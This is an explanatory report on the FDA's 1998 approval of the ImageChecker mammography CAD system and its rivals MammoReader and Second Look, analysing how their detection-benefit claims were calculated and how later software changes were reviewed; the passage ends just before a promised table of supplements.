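# FDA Approval of Mammography CAD, from ImageChecker in 1998 to Learned Systems That Change After Approval

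## How mammography CAD works and how devices reach the US market

On 26 June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the ImageChecker M1000, a computer system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to look for breast cancer. It was made by R2 Technology of Los Altos, California, and was the first commercial product of its kind. It is a type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis (CAD), software that helps clinicians read medical images. The approval covered one version of the program. Until R2 shipped another, the software processed a given image in the same way at every hospital that bought the system.

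Newer medical software can change after approval. Its maker can retrain it on new images, a hospital can tune it to its own patients, and some programs can keep learning while doctors use them. It is unclear how much assurance an approval like ImageChecker's in 1998 provides for such software, since the program in use may no longer be the one the FDA examined.

### Why radiologists miss cancers

Screening mammography means X-raying the breasts of women without symptoms so that cancer can be treated early. Few of these women have cancer. In *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, Hardin (1999) quoted R2's chairman, Bob Wong, as saying that a physician looks at 30 to 50 cases in a standard session and finds three to six cancers in every 1,000 patients. At that rate, several sessions can pass between cancers. The signs are also easy to overlook. Microcalcifications are tiny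 bright specks that are worrying when tightly clustered. Masses are larger pale patches, and those with bright lines radiating from them are more likely to be malignant.

When the FDA (1998) announced ImageChecker's approval, it estimated that routine screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. It attributed about half of the misses to radiologists overlooking the cancer's features and the other half to features that looked benign. At an FDA (1996) workshop on computer-aided diagnosis, Robert Schmidt of the University of Chicago had estimated that 30% of breast cancers were present on mammograms but missed. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as a miss, because a reviewer who knows where a cancer later appeared can often find a trace of it on an older film.

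A second human reader catches some of what the first one overlooks. The FDA put the gain in sensitivity (the share of cancers found) at 5 to 15% in its 2002 *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for Second Look, a rival system from CADx Medical Systems. Few American clinics paid for a second reader, and Schmidt estimated that about 5% of practices used one.

CAD was a cheaper way to get a second look. With both ImageChecker and Second Look, the radiologist first read the films in the usual way, then checked the computer's marks and looked again at those spots on the original films. Second Look's instructions forbade radiologists to base a decision on the printout alone. A mark could therefore help a radiologist find a cancer they had not noticed, but it gave little help with a spot they had seen and judged harmless.

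Software that marks locations in this way is called CADe. CADx software scores or characterises a finding, for instance as probably benign or probably malignant, and CADt software moves urgent cases up the radiologist's queue. ImageChecker and Second Look are both CADe, although the name of Second Look's maker suggests otherwise. Kunio Doi, a Chicago professor who helped develop R2's algorithms, told Hardin that he was not sure what position the FDA would take on a device that could classify a finding as malignant.

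### From film to mark

Both systems worked from X-ray film, so a laser scanner first turned the film into numbers. ImageChecker's scanner produced an image of roughly 6,000 by 6,000 points at a resolution of 50 micrometres.

Second Look then ran two separate searches, according to the FDA. To find microcalcifications, the program filtered the image so that small bright spots stood out. It separated the spots from the background by comparing their brightness with that of their surroundings, and it analysed the shape of each. It then grouped the spots typical of malignant regions, so that every spot in a group lay within 3 millimetres of another, and discarded groups of three or fewer. Finally, it computed how the spots in each group were spread and how their brightness varied, and kept the groups that met its requirements.

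To find masses, the program used a coarser copy of the image, with a resolution of 700 micrometres. A filter highlighted roughly round patches that were brighter than their surroundings, and the program compared their size and shape with reference values.

The final stage combined the candidates from both searches, each with a number proportional to its estimated likelihood of malignancy. Classifiers, which are functions that sort items into groups based on such measurements, assessed each candidate in the context of all the others from the same woman's films and selected the set most likely to contain a cancer. Second Look printed the selected candidates on a sheet of paper, with a rectangle around each suspicious cluster and an ellipse around each suspicious mass. The clinic added the sheet to the woman's folder.

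ImageChecker worked in much the same way. It gave each finding a weight and, if the weight exceeded a set threshold, displayed a triangle over a cluster or an asterisk over a mass. It defined a cluster as three or more bright points within an area about 2.5 millimetres wide.

### Learned, but locked

An engineer can write a rule such as "three points within 2.5 millimetres", but masses vary too much in shape for a single template to fit them. R2 therefore used a neural network, a program whose internal weights are set from examples. According to Hardin, the network learned from hundreds of mammograms how the size and location of features related to known cancers.

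So ImageChecker was a learned system in 1998, but it was also locked. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms defines a locked model as one that provides the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive model has a defined process for changing its own behaviour, so it might mark a film in March and leave the same film unmarked in June. Whether a program is learned depends on where its settings came from, not on whether they change after release. A neural network can stay locked for years, and a program with a single hand-written rule is adaptive if it resets its own threshold every month.

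Locked software gives the same output for the same input, but the equipment around it still adds some variation. In one test of Second Look, investigators ran 25 cancer cases ten times through each of three machines, and the system marked the cancer correctly in 745 of the 750 runs. The five failures presumably came from differences between scans.

A locked program can also perform worse at a new site because the patients and equipment differ. Participants in the FDA's 1996 workshop warned that CAD algorithms could be very sensitive to the sensors that produced their training images. They added that developers often mixed training cases with test cases, which makes a program look better than it is.

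Locked programs remained the norm for two decades. In its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA wrote that the learned software it had authorised so far was typically locked before marketing. It also acknowledged that the traditional approach to device regulation "was not designed for adaptive" technologies.

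### How to measure accuracy

Any claim about CAD, or about a radiologist, rests on a few ratios. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, analysed 458,175 American screening examinations with tomosynthesis, a newer form of mammography that builds a layered picture from X-rays taken at several angles. They counted a cancer as present if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months of the examination and before the next one. Scaled to 1,000 women and rounded to whole people, their results come to this:

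| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 6 | 77 | 83 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 916 | 917 |
| Total | 7 | 993 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader flags, here 6 of 7 (87.4% before rounding the counts to whole women). Specificity is the share of cancer-free women whom the reader does not flag, here 916 of 993 (92.2%). The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the clinic calls back, here 83 of 1,000 (8.3%). Because cancer is rare, about 13 of every 14 recalled women do not have it, even with a specificity above 90%.

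Recall rates vary widely between countries and between doctors. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports rates of 10 to 12% in the United States and a target of about 3 to 7% in organised European programmes. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, updated in 2026, 94.3% of American radiologists reading tomosynthesis had sensitivity in the range experts consider acceptable, but only 71.5% had an acceptable recall rate.

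FDA files from 2002 use the term "work-up rate", which can cover more than recall. In Second Look's trial, it included short-interval follow-up and biopsy recommendations. Radiologists in the trial sent 16.6% of women for work-up before seeing the computer's marks and 17.2% afterwards, and neither figure is comparable with the 8.3% above.

Sensitivity also depends on which cancers go into the test. Second Look marked 85% of 930 cancers that screening had found. It marked 62.7% of 177 cancers that radiologists had overlooked on earlier films.

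The sensitivity of a program that scores its findings depends on its threshold, the score above which it marks a finding. Suppose that a lower threshold in the table detected the seventh cancer but added 60 false alarms. Sensitivity would rise to 100%, and recalls would rise from 83 to 144. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of cancer-free cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the trade-off in one number, from 0.5 for scores no better than chance to 1 for scores that separate cancers from non-cancers perfectly. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cancer-free case.

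Several speakers at the 1996 workshop favoured ROC analysis, partly because the curve does not depend on how common the disease is. But a clinic runs its device at one threshold, and a maker can change that threshold so that radiologists see far more marks without changing the area under the curve (AUC).

Specificity per woman is a poor measure for a program that only places marks, because most women would have at least one false mark. Counting false marks per image is more informative. Schmidt told the workshop that mammography CAD detected about 85% of cancers with one or two false marks per image. At the usual four images per woman, that makes 4,000 to 8,000 false marks and about six correctly marked cancers for every 1,000 women screened.

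### Device classes and the routes to market

US law has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* bases the class on what is needed to give "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. The law also covers software. FDA staff explained at the 1996 workshop that much software is a component or accessory of a device, and that the rest probably counts as a "contrivance", a word in the legal definition of a device.

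A class I device needs only general controls, which are duties that apply across devices, such as registering with the FDA, following good manufacturing practice and labelling the product truthfully. A class II device also needs special controls, which are requirements for that type of device and can include performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. A device belongs in class III if the available information does not show that general and special controls would suffice, and it supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

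Class III is also the default for any type of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976, even if its risk is low. Such a device is in class III unless it is substantially equivalent to a device in a lower class or the FDA puts it in a lower class. ImageChecker was a class III device.

Class III devices reach the market through premarket approval (PMA), which the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the agency's most stringent type of application. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence about its own device. Under the FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies*, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed, and effective if it will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population. The evidence of effectiveness must come principally from well-controlled investigations, though the agency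 can also accept partially controlled studies and well-documented case histories, but not isolated case reports.

That wording leaves open what counts as a clinically significant result. A maker of screening software can cite the extra cancers found, without following women for years to see whether fewer die. R2's main claim, for example, was that radiologists who used ImageChecker found almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80.

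Two features of the PMA test suit a locked product. First, the FDA judges a device for its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions that the maker states. ImageChecker was meant to mark regions on routine screening mammograms for a radiologist who had already completed a first reading, so the approval does not support showing the marks before that reading. Second, the rules for well-controlled investigations require a test device that is "standardized in its composition or design and performance". Software that rewrites itself during the trial would have difficulty meeting that condition.

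Most devices with a counterpart already on sale can take a shorter route, the 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker compares its product with a predicate, a device that is legally on the market. The FDA clears the product if it finds the two substantially equivalent, which requires that they have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. By law, the agency may request only the minimum information it needs to decide. Clearance therefore establishes that a device is about as good as its predicate, and how good that is depends on the evidence behind the predicate.

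De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but carry low to moderate risk. The maker proposes special controls, and if the FDA agrees that these (or general controls alone) give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, it puts the device in class I or II. The device can then serve as a predicate for later products, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. The FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)* explains that at first, including in R2's day, a maker had to file a 510(k) and fail before applying, and that makers have been able to apply directly only since 2012.

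### Approved, not cleared

ImageChecker reached the US market through premarket approval. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database shows that the agency received the application on 16 December 1997 and approved it a little over six months later. Accounts of the device often call it "FDA-cleared", which is wrong.

The FDA itself has not always distinguished "cleared" from "approved". The programme of its 1996 workshop listed two Pap smear readers under "Cleared Devices", although the agency had approved both through PMA the year before. In an older version of its guidance, the FDA told makers of class III devices to file a PMA application to obtain "marketing clearance".

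US law distinguishes clearance from approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012) provides that a finding of substantial equivalence does not "in any way denote official approval of the device". A company that suggests otherwise is guilty of misbranding. FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* had the same wording in January 2025. Someone who mistakes ImageChecker for a cleared device will look for a predicate that never existed, and may overlook the clinical evidence that R2 had to produce itself. This mistake has become easier to make since 21 February 2020, when the FDA moved this type of software out of class III and opened the 510(k) route to ImageChecker's successors.

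## The 1998 ImageChecker approval and how its benefit was calculated

R2 had to supply its own evidence, but while it was developing ImageChecker nobody had settled what that evidence should be. The FDA had begun to receive premarket approval applications for devices that did part of a doctor's reasoning, but its reviewers had no guidance on how to assess them. On 26 January 1996 the FDA held a public workshop in Rockville, Maryland, as a first step towards writing that guidance. FDA staff asked which features of these devices should determine how closely the agency oversees them, and how to measure the devices' performance.

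### What the speakers wanted measured

Much of the advice came from people who worked on Pap smears, cervical cell samples that a technician examines under a microscope for early signs of cancer. Stanley Lapidus of Tufts University wanted makers to report at least sensitivity and specificity together, and to report both for a person who reviewed the same material without the device. He wanted the label to state if the device was worse than the person at separating sick from healthy, because he argued that users would otherwise assume anything with FDA approval was better than a human.

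David Zahniser of Cytyc, a company working on Pap smear automation, was concerned that people concentrate harder than usual during a trial and that an unusually high share of diseased cases also affects their alertness. He therefore wanted trials with two arms, one with the device and one without, so that both groups would be equally alert. He also asked whether a device might raise or lower alertness in everyday work. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories feared that staff would become complacent and detect less, and he suggested that the FDA require specificity studies after approval.

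The discussion then turned to test data and the habit of mixing training cases with test cases. A program's settings closely fit its training cases, including their accidental features, so it scores better on them than on films from new patients. One suggestion was to have outside experts run the algorithm on representative data to confirm the maker's results, but the companies present were wary of exposing trade secrets. Participants also wanted each maker to establish which range of scanners its program worked with.

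They were less worried about false marks. They thought a device meant to draw attention would mark many healthy areas, and that users would learn to cope through training and experience. They believed the FDA should not hold a device that only aided diagnosis to the same standard as one that made the diagnosis. That argument suited R2, whose program left every decision to the radiologist.

The FDA had already approved two devices that worked this way. In 1995 it approved PAPNET, from Neuromedical Systems, and AutoPap 300, from NeoPath, but only to rescreen slides that a person had already read as negative. It had approved no computer for the first reading. Under that restriction, a device that fails leaves the patient no worse off, provided the technicians read the slides as carefully as they would without it. NeoPath's Carl Youngmann told the workshop that a new device needed a measured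 baseline, including tests in its intended use, tests of sensitivity on historical and current cases, and repeated runs to see whether the results agreed. The FDA could then judge later versions against that baseline.

ImageChecker applied the same arrangement to X-ray films. Robert Schmidt had told the workshop that the University of Chicago's software could mark, in retrospect, about half of the lesions that radiologists had missed. R2, which had licensed the Chicago research, based its case for approval on the same kind of count. It collected old films on which radiologists had missed cancers, ran the software on them, and counted how many of the cancers the software marked.

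### Six months at the FDA

R2 filed its application on 16 December 1997. It had been selling the system in Europe since that spring and had placed about six units, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). The magazine also reported that R2 had a commercial reason to welcome premarket approval, the most demanding route. If the FDA required it for mammography CAD, R2's competitors would have to go through the same process, and those without enough money would drop out.

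The FDA's Radiological Devices Panel, a committee of outside experts, unanimously endorsed the application, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, told the panel that the system could mark 31 to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than doctors were then identifying. The vote was presumably on 11 May 1998, since the FDA lists no other panel meeting between the application and the approval.

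The FDA approved ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. Its approval statement allowed radiologists to use the device only after a first reading and described the purpose as "minimizing observational oversights". That wording limits the benefit to cancers that a radiologist did not notice and excludes those that a radiologist saw and judged harmless, which the FDA estimated were half of those missed.

When the FDA announced the approval, it said that in studies ImageChecker had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88, and that R2's clinical studies had involved more than 40,000 mammograms. The FDA did not show how it calculated the improvement, but the other figures in its announcement come close to explaining it. Of the 20 cancers that radiologists missed, they had simply overlooked about 10. In a study that R2's collaborators published two years later,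 the software marked about 77% of missed cancers. Applying that rate to the 10 overlooked cancers would add 7.7 to the 80 already detected, for a total of 87.7, or "almost 88".

If the figure arose that way, "improved" was too strong a word. The increase from 80 to 88 cancers found was projected from old films, not observed in radiologists' performance. It holds only if radiologists respond to the marks as the calculation requires.

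Some radiologists were unimpressed. Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that the system was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". He asked whether clinics would want to pay its $179,500 list price plus running costs. But the rise from 80 to 88 cancers is a relative gain of 10%, in the middle of the 5 to 15% that the FDA later attributed to a second human reader.

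### Counting the cancers on old films

The FDA later published a summary of safety and effectiveness for each of ImageChecker's first two rivals, but its online record for ImageChecker links to none. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne et al., 2000) gives the fullest description of R2's method in the medical literature of the time. Burhenne et al. collected 1,083 cancers that screening had detected at 13 facilities. According to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000), the cancers came from nearly 300,000 screening mammograms, which works out to between three and four per 1,000.

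For 427 of these women, the researchers also obtained the previous screening mammogram (the prior). Screening later found cancer in all of these women, so any cancer visible on a prior was one that the clinic had passed over. With hindsight, radiologists could see the cancer on 286 priors (67%). Panels of radiologists then read these 286 without being told where the cancer was. The researchers used an index of the panels' answers to judge that 115 priors (27% of the 427) had warranted recall. The software had marked the cancer on 89 of those 115, which is the 77% given above.

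Burhenne et al. also used these numbers to estimate the original radiologists' sensitivity. They counted the 427 cancers as found and the 115 as missed, which gives 427 / (427 + 115), or 79%. This works if each round of screening resembles the last, so that a clinic that finds 427 cancers this year also misses 115 that it will find next time. The researchers collected only cancers found by screening mammograms, so the estimate leaves out those that appeared as a lump between screenings. Real sensitivity was therefore probably lower.

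Adding all 89 marked cancers to the 427 would raise sensitivity from 79% to 95%. R2's chairman similarly told Hardin in 1999 that the system could recover about 80% of missed cancers. The FDA's increase from 80 to 88 amounts to recovering only 40% of them. The agency's figure is more defensible, since it seems to count only overlooked cancers. Burhenne et al. were also careful, concluding only that prompting "could have potentially helped".

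### MammoReader's 23%, step by step

The benefit calculation is easiest to follow in the file of a competitor, MammoReader, made by Intelligent Systems Software of Clearwater, Florida, and approved on 15 January 2002. Innolitics' *Second Look* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence for MammoReader. The page lists MammoReader under the name of its rival, Second Look, and the company iCAD now holds the approvals for both.

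The company gathered 327 women with cancer from six clinical sites. Each had had an earlier screening mammogram, up to 31 months before, that a radiologist had read as negative. Three experienced radiologists examined each case with the old films, the new films and both reports in front of them. They answered two questions independently: whether the cancer was visible on the prior, and whether they would have recalled the woman if someone had drawn their attention to that spot. A lesion that passed the second test was "actionable". On 162 priors, no radiologist found an actionable lesion. The other 165 divide as follows:

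| Radiologists who would have acted | Priors | Marked by MammoReader | Weight | Weighted priors | Weighted and marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 53 | 39 |
| 2 of 3 | 56 | 41 | 2/3 | 37.3 | 27.3 |
| 1 of 3 | 56 | 26 | 1/3 | 18.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | 165 | 106 | | 109 | 75 |

Each weight is the company's estimate of the chance that a radiologist in a clinic would act on the lesion once the software had pointed to it. If two of the three radiologists would have acted, the weight was two thirds. The weighted totals therefore equal the averages across the three radiologists. On average, a radiologist would have acted on 109 priors, 75 of them with a correct mark. Dividing 75 by 327 gives 22.9%, the source of the FDA's statement that 23% of women with breast cancer and an earlier screening mammogram could have had their cancers found sooner, by 14 months on average.

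The result depends heavily on the weights. If only unanimous lesions counted, the figure would be 39 of 327, or 12%. If one vote were enough, it would be 106 of 327, or 32%. The FDA gave a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 28%, which matches the interval for a simple count of 75 cases in 327. It accounts for chance in which women entered the study, but not for uncertainty about the weights.

The weights are probably too high, because the three radiologists knew the lesion was a cancer. The FDA acknowledged in the summary that unblinded judgements may have inflated the percentage. It also said that the company had not designed the study to measure how many additional cancers the device would find in a screening population, which includes women with no earlier mammogram.

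The same file illustrates two of the 1996 concerns. In a benchmark test on 465 cancers, MammoReader marked at least one cancerous region in 89.3% of cases. On the current films of the 327 women, it marked 83.2% of the cancers that a radiologist had located, and on their earlier films it marked 69% of the actionable lesions after weighting. Part of the decline reflects harder cases. The summary does not state whether the developers had also used the benchmark films to build the program, so some training cases may have leaked into that test.

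To test how much scanning affected the results, the company digitised 60 cancer cases twice on each of three scanners. MammoReader agreed with its original run on whether to mark a given lesion in a given view 93.3% of the time. The software was locked, so all the disagreement came from scanning the film. Overall sensitivity barely changed because the numbers of marks gained and lost were almost equal, but a woman's cancer could be marked on one scan and not on the next.

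### Second Look's 26.2%

Second Look, approved on 31 January 2002, had a stricter study and a larger claim. According to the FDA, 17 institutions enrolled 402 women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal or benign in the 24 months before another screening found cancer. Both sets of films were available for 377 women. Three radiologists read the earlier films without seeing the later ones, and at least one of them asked for a work-up in 313 cases. Two other radiologists, who had the later films, confirmed that in 177 of these cases at least one of the three had identified the site of the cancer.

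Second Look marked 111 of the 177 cancers (62.7%). The investigators then reduced this number according to the share of the panel that had flagged each cancer, much as the makers of MammoReader did, which left 80.3 cancers.

The investigators called this a minimum because they assumed that every panel member who had not flagged a cancer had noticed it and thought it harmless, so a mark would have changed nothing. Some of those members might never have noticed the cancer, in which case a mark could have helped, but the study had not recorded whether they noticed it.

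The percentage also depends on what the 80.3 is divided by. MammoReader's makers divided by all the priors, while Second Look's investigators divided by the missed cancers that someone could see in hindsight. There were 242 of these in 313 of the 377 priors, and the investigators assumed that the cancer was visible in all of the other 64, for a total of 306. Dividing 80.3 by 306 gave 26.2%, and the FDA described this as a reduction in missed cancers of at least that much. Dividing by all 377 priors would have given 21.3%.

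On a common base the three products look almost identical:

| | ImageChecker | MammoReader | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors examined | 427 | 327 | 377 |
| Marked by the software and judged actionable | 89 | 75 | 80.3 |
| Share of all priors | 20.8% | 22.9% | 21.3% |
| Headline figure | 77% of missed cancers | 23% of cancers in women with a prior | 26.2% of visible missed cancers |

"At least" is also hard to defend for Second Look. On 200 priors no panel member flagged the cancer, but on 136 of them (68%) at least one member asked for a work-up of something else. In the company's other trial, radiologists reading ordinary screening films sent 16.6% of women for work-up. Three radiologists working at that rate could together flag at most half of any set of films. The panel was therefore probably readier to act than a radiologist in a clinic, as Zahniser's remarks about trial participants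 suggest, and a readier panel produces larger weights.

### What radiologists would have to do

All of these calculations assume that the radiologist takes a correct mark seriously. MammoReader's radiologists judged one lesion they knew was cancer, and the panels for ImageChecker and Second Look read the old films blind. In a clinic, a correct mark appears among many false ones. MammoReader put 1,099 marks on 300 routine examinations, or about 3,700 for every 1,000 women. If screening finds three to six cancers per 1,000 women and 23% of them could have been found a round earlier, about one of those 3,700 marks points to a cancer that the radiologist overlooked and would act on. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of marks in a row may well dismiss that one too.

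Robert Nishikawa and colleagues at the University of Chicago later tested this step in a controlled study of radiologists reading with CAD. Sensitivity rose by 10 percent and the recall rate also rose, according to Health Imaging's *AJR* report. If the 10 percent is a relative increase, it matches the rise from 80 to 88 that the FDA projected in 1998.

The calculation also assumes that radiologists read the films as carefully as before, even though they know the computer will check them. Neither the FDA's instructions nor the makers' studies could ensure this. The instructions told radiologists to complete an ordinary reading first and never to cancel a work-up because the software had left a spot unmarked. In MammoReader's trial of recall rates, radiologists did not know whether they would get the computer's marks for a case until they had finished their own reading. This helped make the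 comparison fair, but it removed any reason to read less carefully, and radiologists at a clinic that owns the machine have that reason with every patient. Whether they did read less carefully has to be judged from studies of routine screening.

### How many more women would be called back

The last condition is that radiologists ignore the false marks. The makers had direct measurements for this condition, but their three methods gave three different results.

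For ImageChecker, Burhenne et al. compared the recall rates of 14 radiologists before and after their clinics installed the system. The rate was 8.3% before and 7.6% after, with no statistically significant increase. Differences between the women screened in the two periods, or other changes over that time, could easily have hidden a modest effect of the system's marks.

Second Look's trial compared decisions about the same women, so differences between women could not affect the result. Ten radiologists at five institutions read 3,946 consecutive screening mammograms, recorded their decisions, then looked at the computer's printout and decided again. They sent 657 women for work-up before seeing the marks and 677 after, raising the rate from 16.6% to 17.2%. The FDA called the increase statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals of the two rates overlapped, but that comparison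 suits separate groups of women, not the same women assessed twice. All 20 changes were additions caused by the second look at the films, so the increase of about one woman in 200 was small but not due to chance.

The same file puts the radiologists' rate in the months before the trial at 13.3%. The FDA took the rise from 13.3% to 16.6% as evidence of how much radiologists vary between periods, and considered the effect of the marks trivial by comparison. But the confidence intervals for the two rates did not overlap, so something other than chance probably contributed to the rise. The radiologists may have been more cautious because they knew someone was recording their decisions, or because they expected the computer to check them. If the second explanation is right, comparing their decisions before and after they see the marks in the same session misses most of the computer's effect.

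MammoReader's makers used 300 consecutive screening examinations from July 2000. Ten radiologists each read a random half of the cases with the computer's help and the other half without, so that five radiologists read each case with help and five without. They called women back in 15.1% of the 1,500 unaided readings and 18.1% of the 1,500 aided ones, a relative increase of 20%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

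Individual radiologists differed widely from the average. One recalled 19.3% of women without help and 30.0% with it, while another went from 18.0% to 15.3%. If radiologists followed the instructions, the software could only add recalls, so a fall must reflect either chance differences in the cases each radiologist received or a failure to follow the instructions. In written notes, four radiologists recorded a total of nine recalls that they would not have made without the computer. Nine in 1,500 is 0.6%, almost exactly Second Look's increase. Because the notes were optional, nine is a minimum, and the true effect of the marks is probably between 0.6 and 3 percentage points.

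If roughly one woman in 1,000 has a cancer found earlier, a 0.6 percentage point increase in the recall rate means six extra women called back for each of these women, and a 3-point increase means 30. The FDA judged the larger increase acceptable for MammoReader because of the improvement in earlier detection. It approved both rivals without consulting the Radiological Devices Panel, reasoning that the panel had already reviewed substantially the same information. R2's method had become the accepted way to demonstrate a benefit, but its plan to keep out competitors through a costly procedure had not stopped these two.

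### From 30,500 cancers to "up to 23.4%"

R2 meanwhile revised its own claim several times. In June 1999 it told Hardin that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, ImageChecker could identify another 12,800. R2 probably derived this figure from its statement a year earlier that radiologists overlooked up to 15% of breast cancers and that the software detected up to 85% of those, since 15% of 85% is 12.75%. For version 2.2 of the software, Diagnostic Imaging reported an estimate of 14,200. R2 had tested that version on data from the trials behind the 1998 approval. If its engineers had consulted those cases while improving the program, the new figure would be too high, for the reason participants had given in 1996.

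On 16 May 2000 the FDA approved supplement S007, a request to change the effectiveness claim on ImageChecker's label, according to beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*, a web copy of the agency's record. The new, larger claim was that ImageChecker could lead to early detection of 30,500 more breast cancers for every 100,000 that screening currently found.

That number comes from beudamed's copy of the record for a later supplement, S012, and may be a typing error. In AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001), R2 gave the figure as "up to an additional 20,500". The counts Burhenne et al. published in the same month as the approval fit R2's figure better, since 89 of 427 is 20.8%.

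The sentence overstated the benefit, whichever number was right. It referred to "additional" cancers, but the studies had looked only at cancers that screening found a round later. If a clinic starts using CAD and its radiologists respond as hoped, it will find its usual cancers in the first year plus some that it would otherwise have found in the next. After that, the yearly total falls back to roughly its old level, and the benefit is that some women are diagnosed sooner. The sentence also extended the result to all cancers found by screening, although the evidence came from the 427 of 1,083 women whose earlier mammograms the researchers had obtained.

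In February 2002 R2 applied for a change, and the FDA approved it six days later as S012. The new text stated that using ImageChecker could result in earlier detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers currently detected with screening mammography, in women who had had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier. The confidence interval was 19.4 to 27.4%, which is what 100 cancers out of 427 would produce. Those 100 would be about 9% of all 1,083 cancers in the study, though some of the women with no earlier mammogram in the study must have had one elsewhere.

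If the old figure was 30,500, the FDA had cut the claim by a quarter. If it was 20,500, the percentage went up and only the wording became more modest. The new text closely resembled the FDA's conclusion on MammoReader four weeks earlier, including the restriction to women with a previous mammogram, so the agency may have wanted competing labels to be comparable.

In a later press text for a tabletop version, R2 Technology wrote that clinical trials had demonstrated earlier detection of up to 23.4 percent of cancers found by screening, but it left out the condition about the earlier mammogram. By October 2002 R2 had another FDA-approved claim, worded like Second Look's, of a reduction in missed cancers of "at least 33.6%", according to AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002). The number is consistent with 96 recovered cancers among the 286 that Burhenne et al. had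 found visible in hindsight, so R2 seems to have kept its own cases and adopted its rival's smaller denominator.

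## How changes to the approved software were reviewed

By February 2002, when the FDA approved the 23.4% claim, R2 had replaced ImageChecker's detection software at least twice. It had also changed how the marks looked and connected the program to another film scanner and to a digital X-ray machine. The FDA's online record for the device lists 26 supplements, which are applications to change a device that already has premarket approval. They are numbered up to S027, with S023 missing, possibly because R2 withdrew it. R2 filed the first 21 by November 2004, about one every four months.

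### Which changes need permission

Section 814.39 of the federal rules on medical devices governs changes to approved software. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (1996), a company must apply to the FDA before making any change "affecting the safety or effectiveness of the device". This includes improvements, so R2 could not send clinics a program that found more cancers until the FDA had agreed.

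The rule lists the types of change that need FDA review if they affect safety or effectiveness, including changes to uses, labels, packaging, factories, components and performance specifications. If a change affects neither, such as an editorial correction to a label, the company only has to mention it in its periodic reports to the FDA. The company makes the first judgement about whether a change needs review, because the rule puts that burden mainly on the company. Locked software makes the judgement easier to check. If the old and new versions put identical marks on thousands of stored films, the change was probably harmless.

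The exemption for harmless changes has remained in the rule. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) repeated it, and the eCFR's *Premarket Approval of Medical Devices*, a continuously updated edition of the code, still listed the section in July 2026.

A supplement has to contain only the information that supports the change, so R2 did not have to prove again that CAD was useful each time it improved the program. The FDA had 180 days to respond, as it did for an original application. In practice it uses several tracks, which the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes along with the alternatives to a supplement:

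| Route | Type of change | When the maker may introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| New PMA | A new generation of the device, or a different patient population | After a full new approval |
| Panel-track supplement | A new use, or a significant change in design or performance, that needs substantial clinical data | After approval, sometimes with advice from an outside panel |
| 180-day supplement | A significant change to software, design, components or labelling, where the original clinical data should still apply | After approval |
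| Real-time supplement | A minor change to software, design or labelling | After approval, which the FDA and the maker discuss in a meeting or similar exchange |
| Special supplement | Stronger warnings, extra quality checks, removal of unsupported claims | Before approval, once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies |
| 30-day notice | New manufacturing methods | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects |
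| Periodic report | Changes that do not affect safety or effectiveness | Immediately |

The special supplement is only for changes to labelling, quality control and manufacturing that make a device safer. A maker cannot use it to release new detection software early, even if the new algorithm is better.

The choice between the 180-day and panel tracks depends more on whether the original clinical evidence still applies than on how much of the device has changed. In its 2008 guidance on choosing a type of supplement, the FDA gave the example of a contact lens approved for up to seven days' continuous wear, whose maker wanted to sell the same lens for 30 days' wear. Longer wear could cause more eye infections, so the maker had to supply substantial new clinical data on the panel track. New software, by contrast, can often go through the 180-day track with laboratory tests alone, or with a small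 clinical study to link the old evidence to the new version.

For ImageChecker, relying on the original evidence meant assuming that radiologists would respond to the new version's marks as they had to the old ones. That assumption is plausible if the new version makes fewer false marks, but it would be much less plausible for a version that found more cancers by marking twice as many spots.

### Eight changes and how long they took

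Beudamed's copies of the FDA's records give the dates for each supplement. The eight supplements below cover the main kinds of change, and the last column shows the number of days from when the FDA received the application to when it made a decision.

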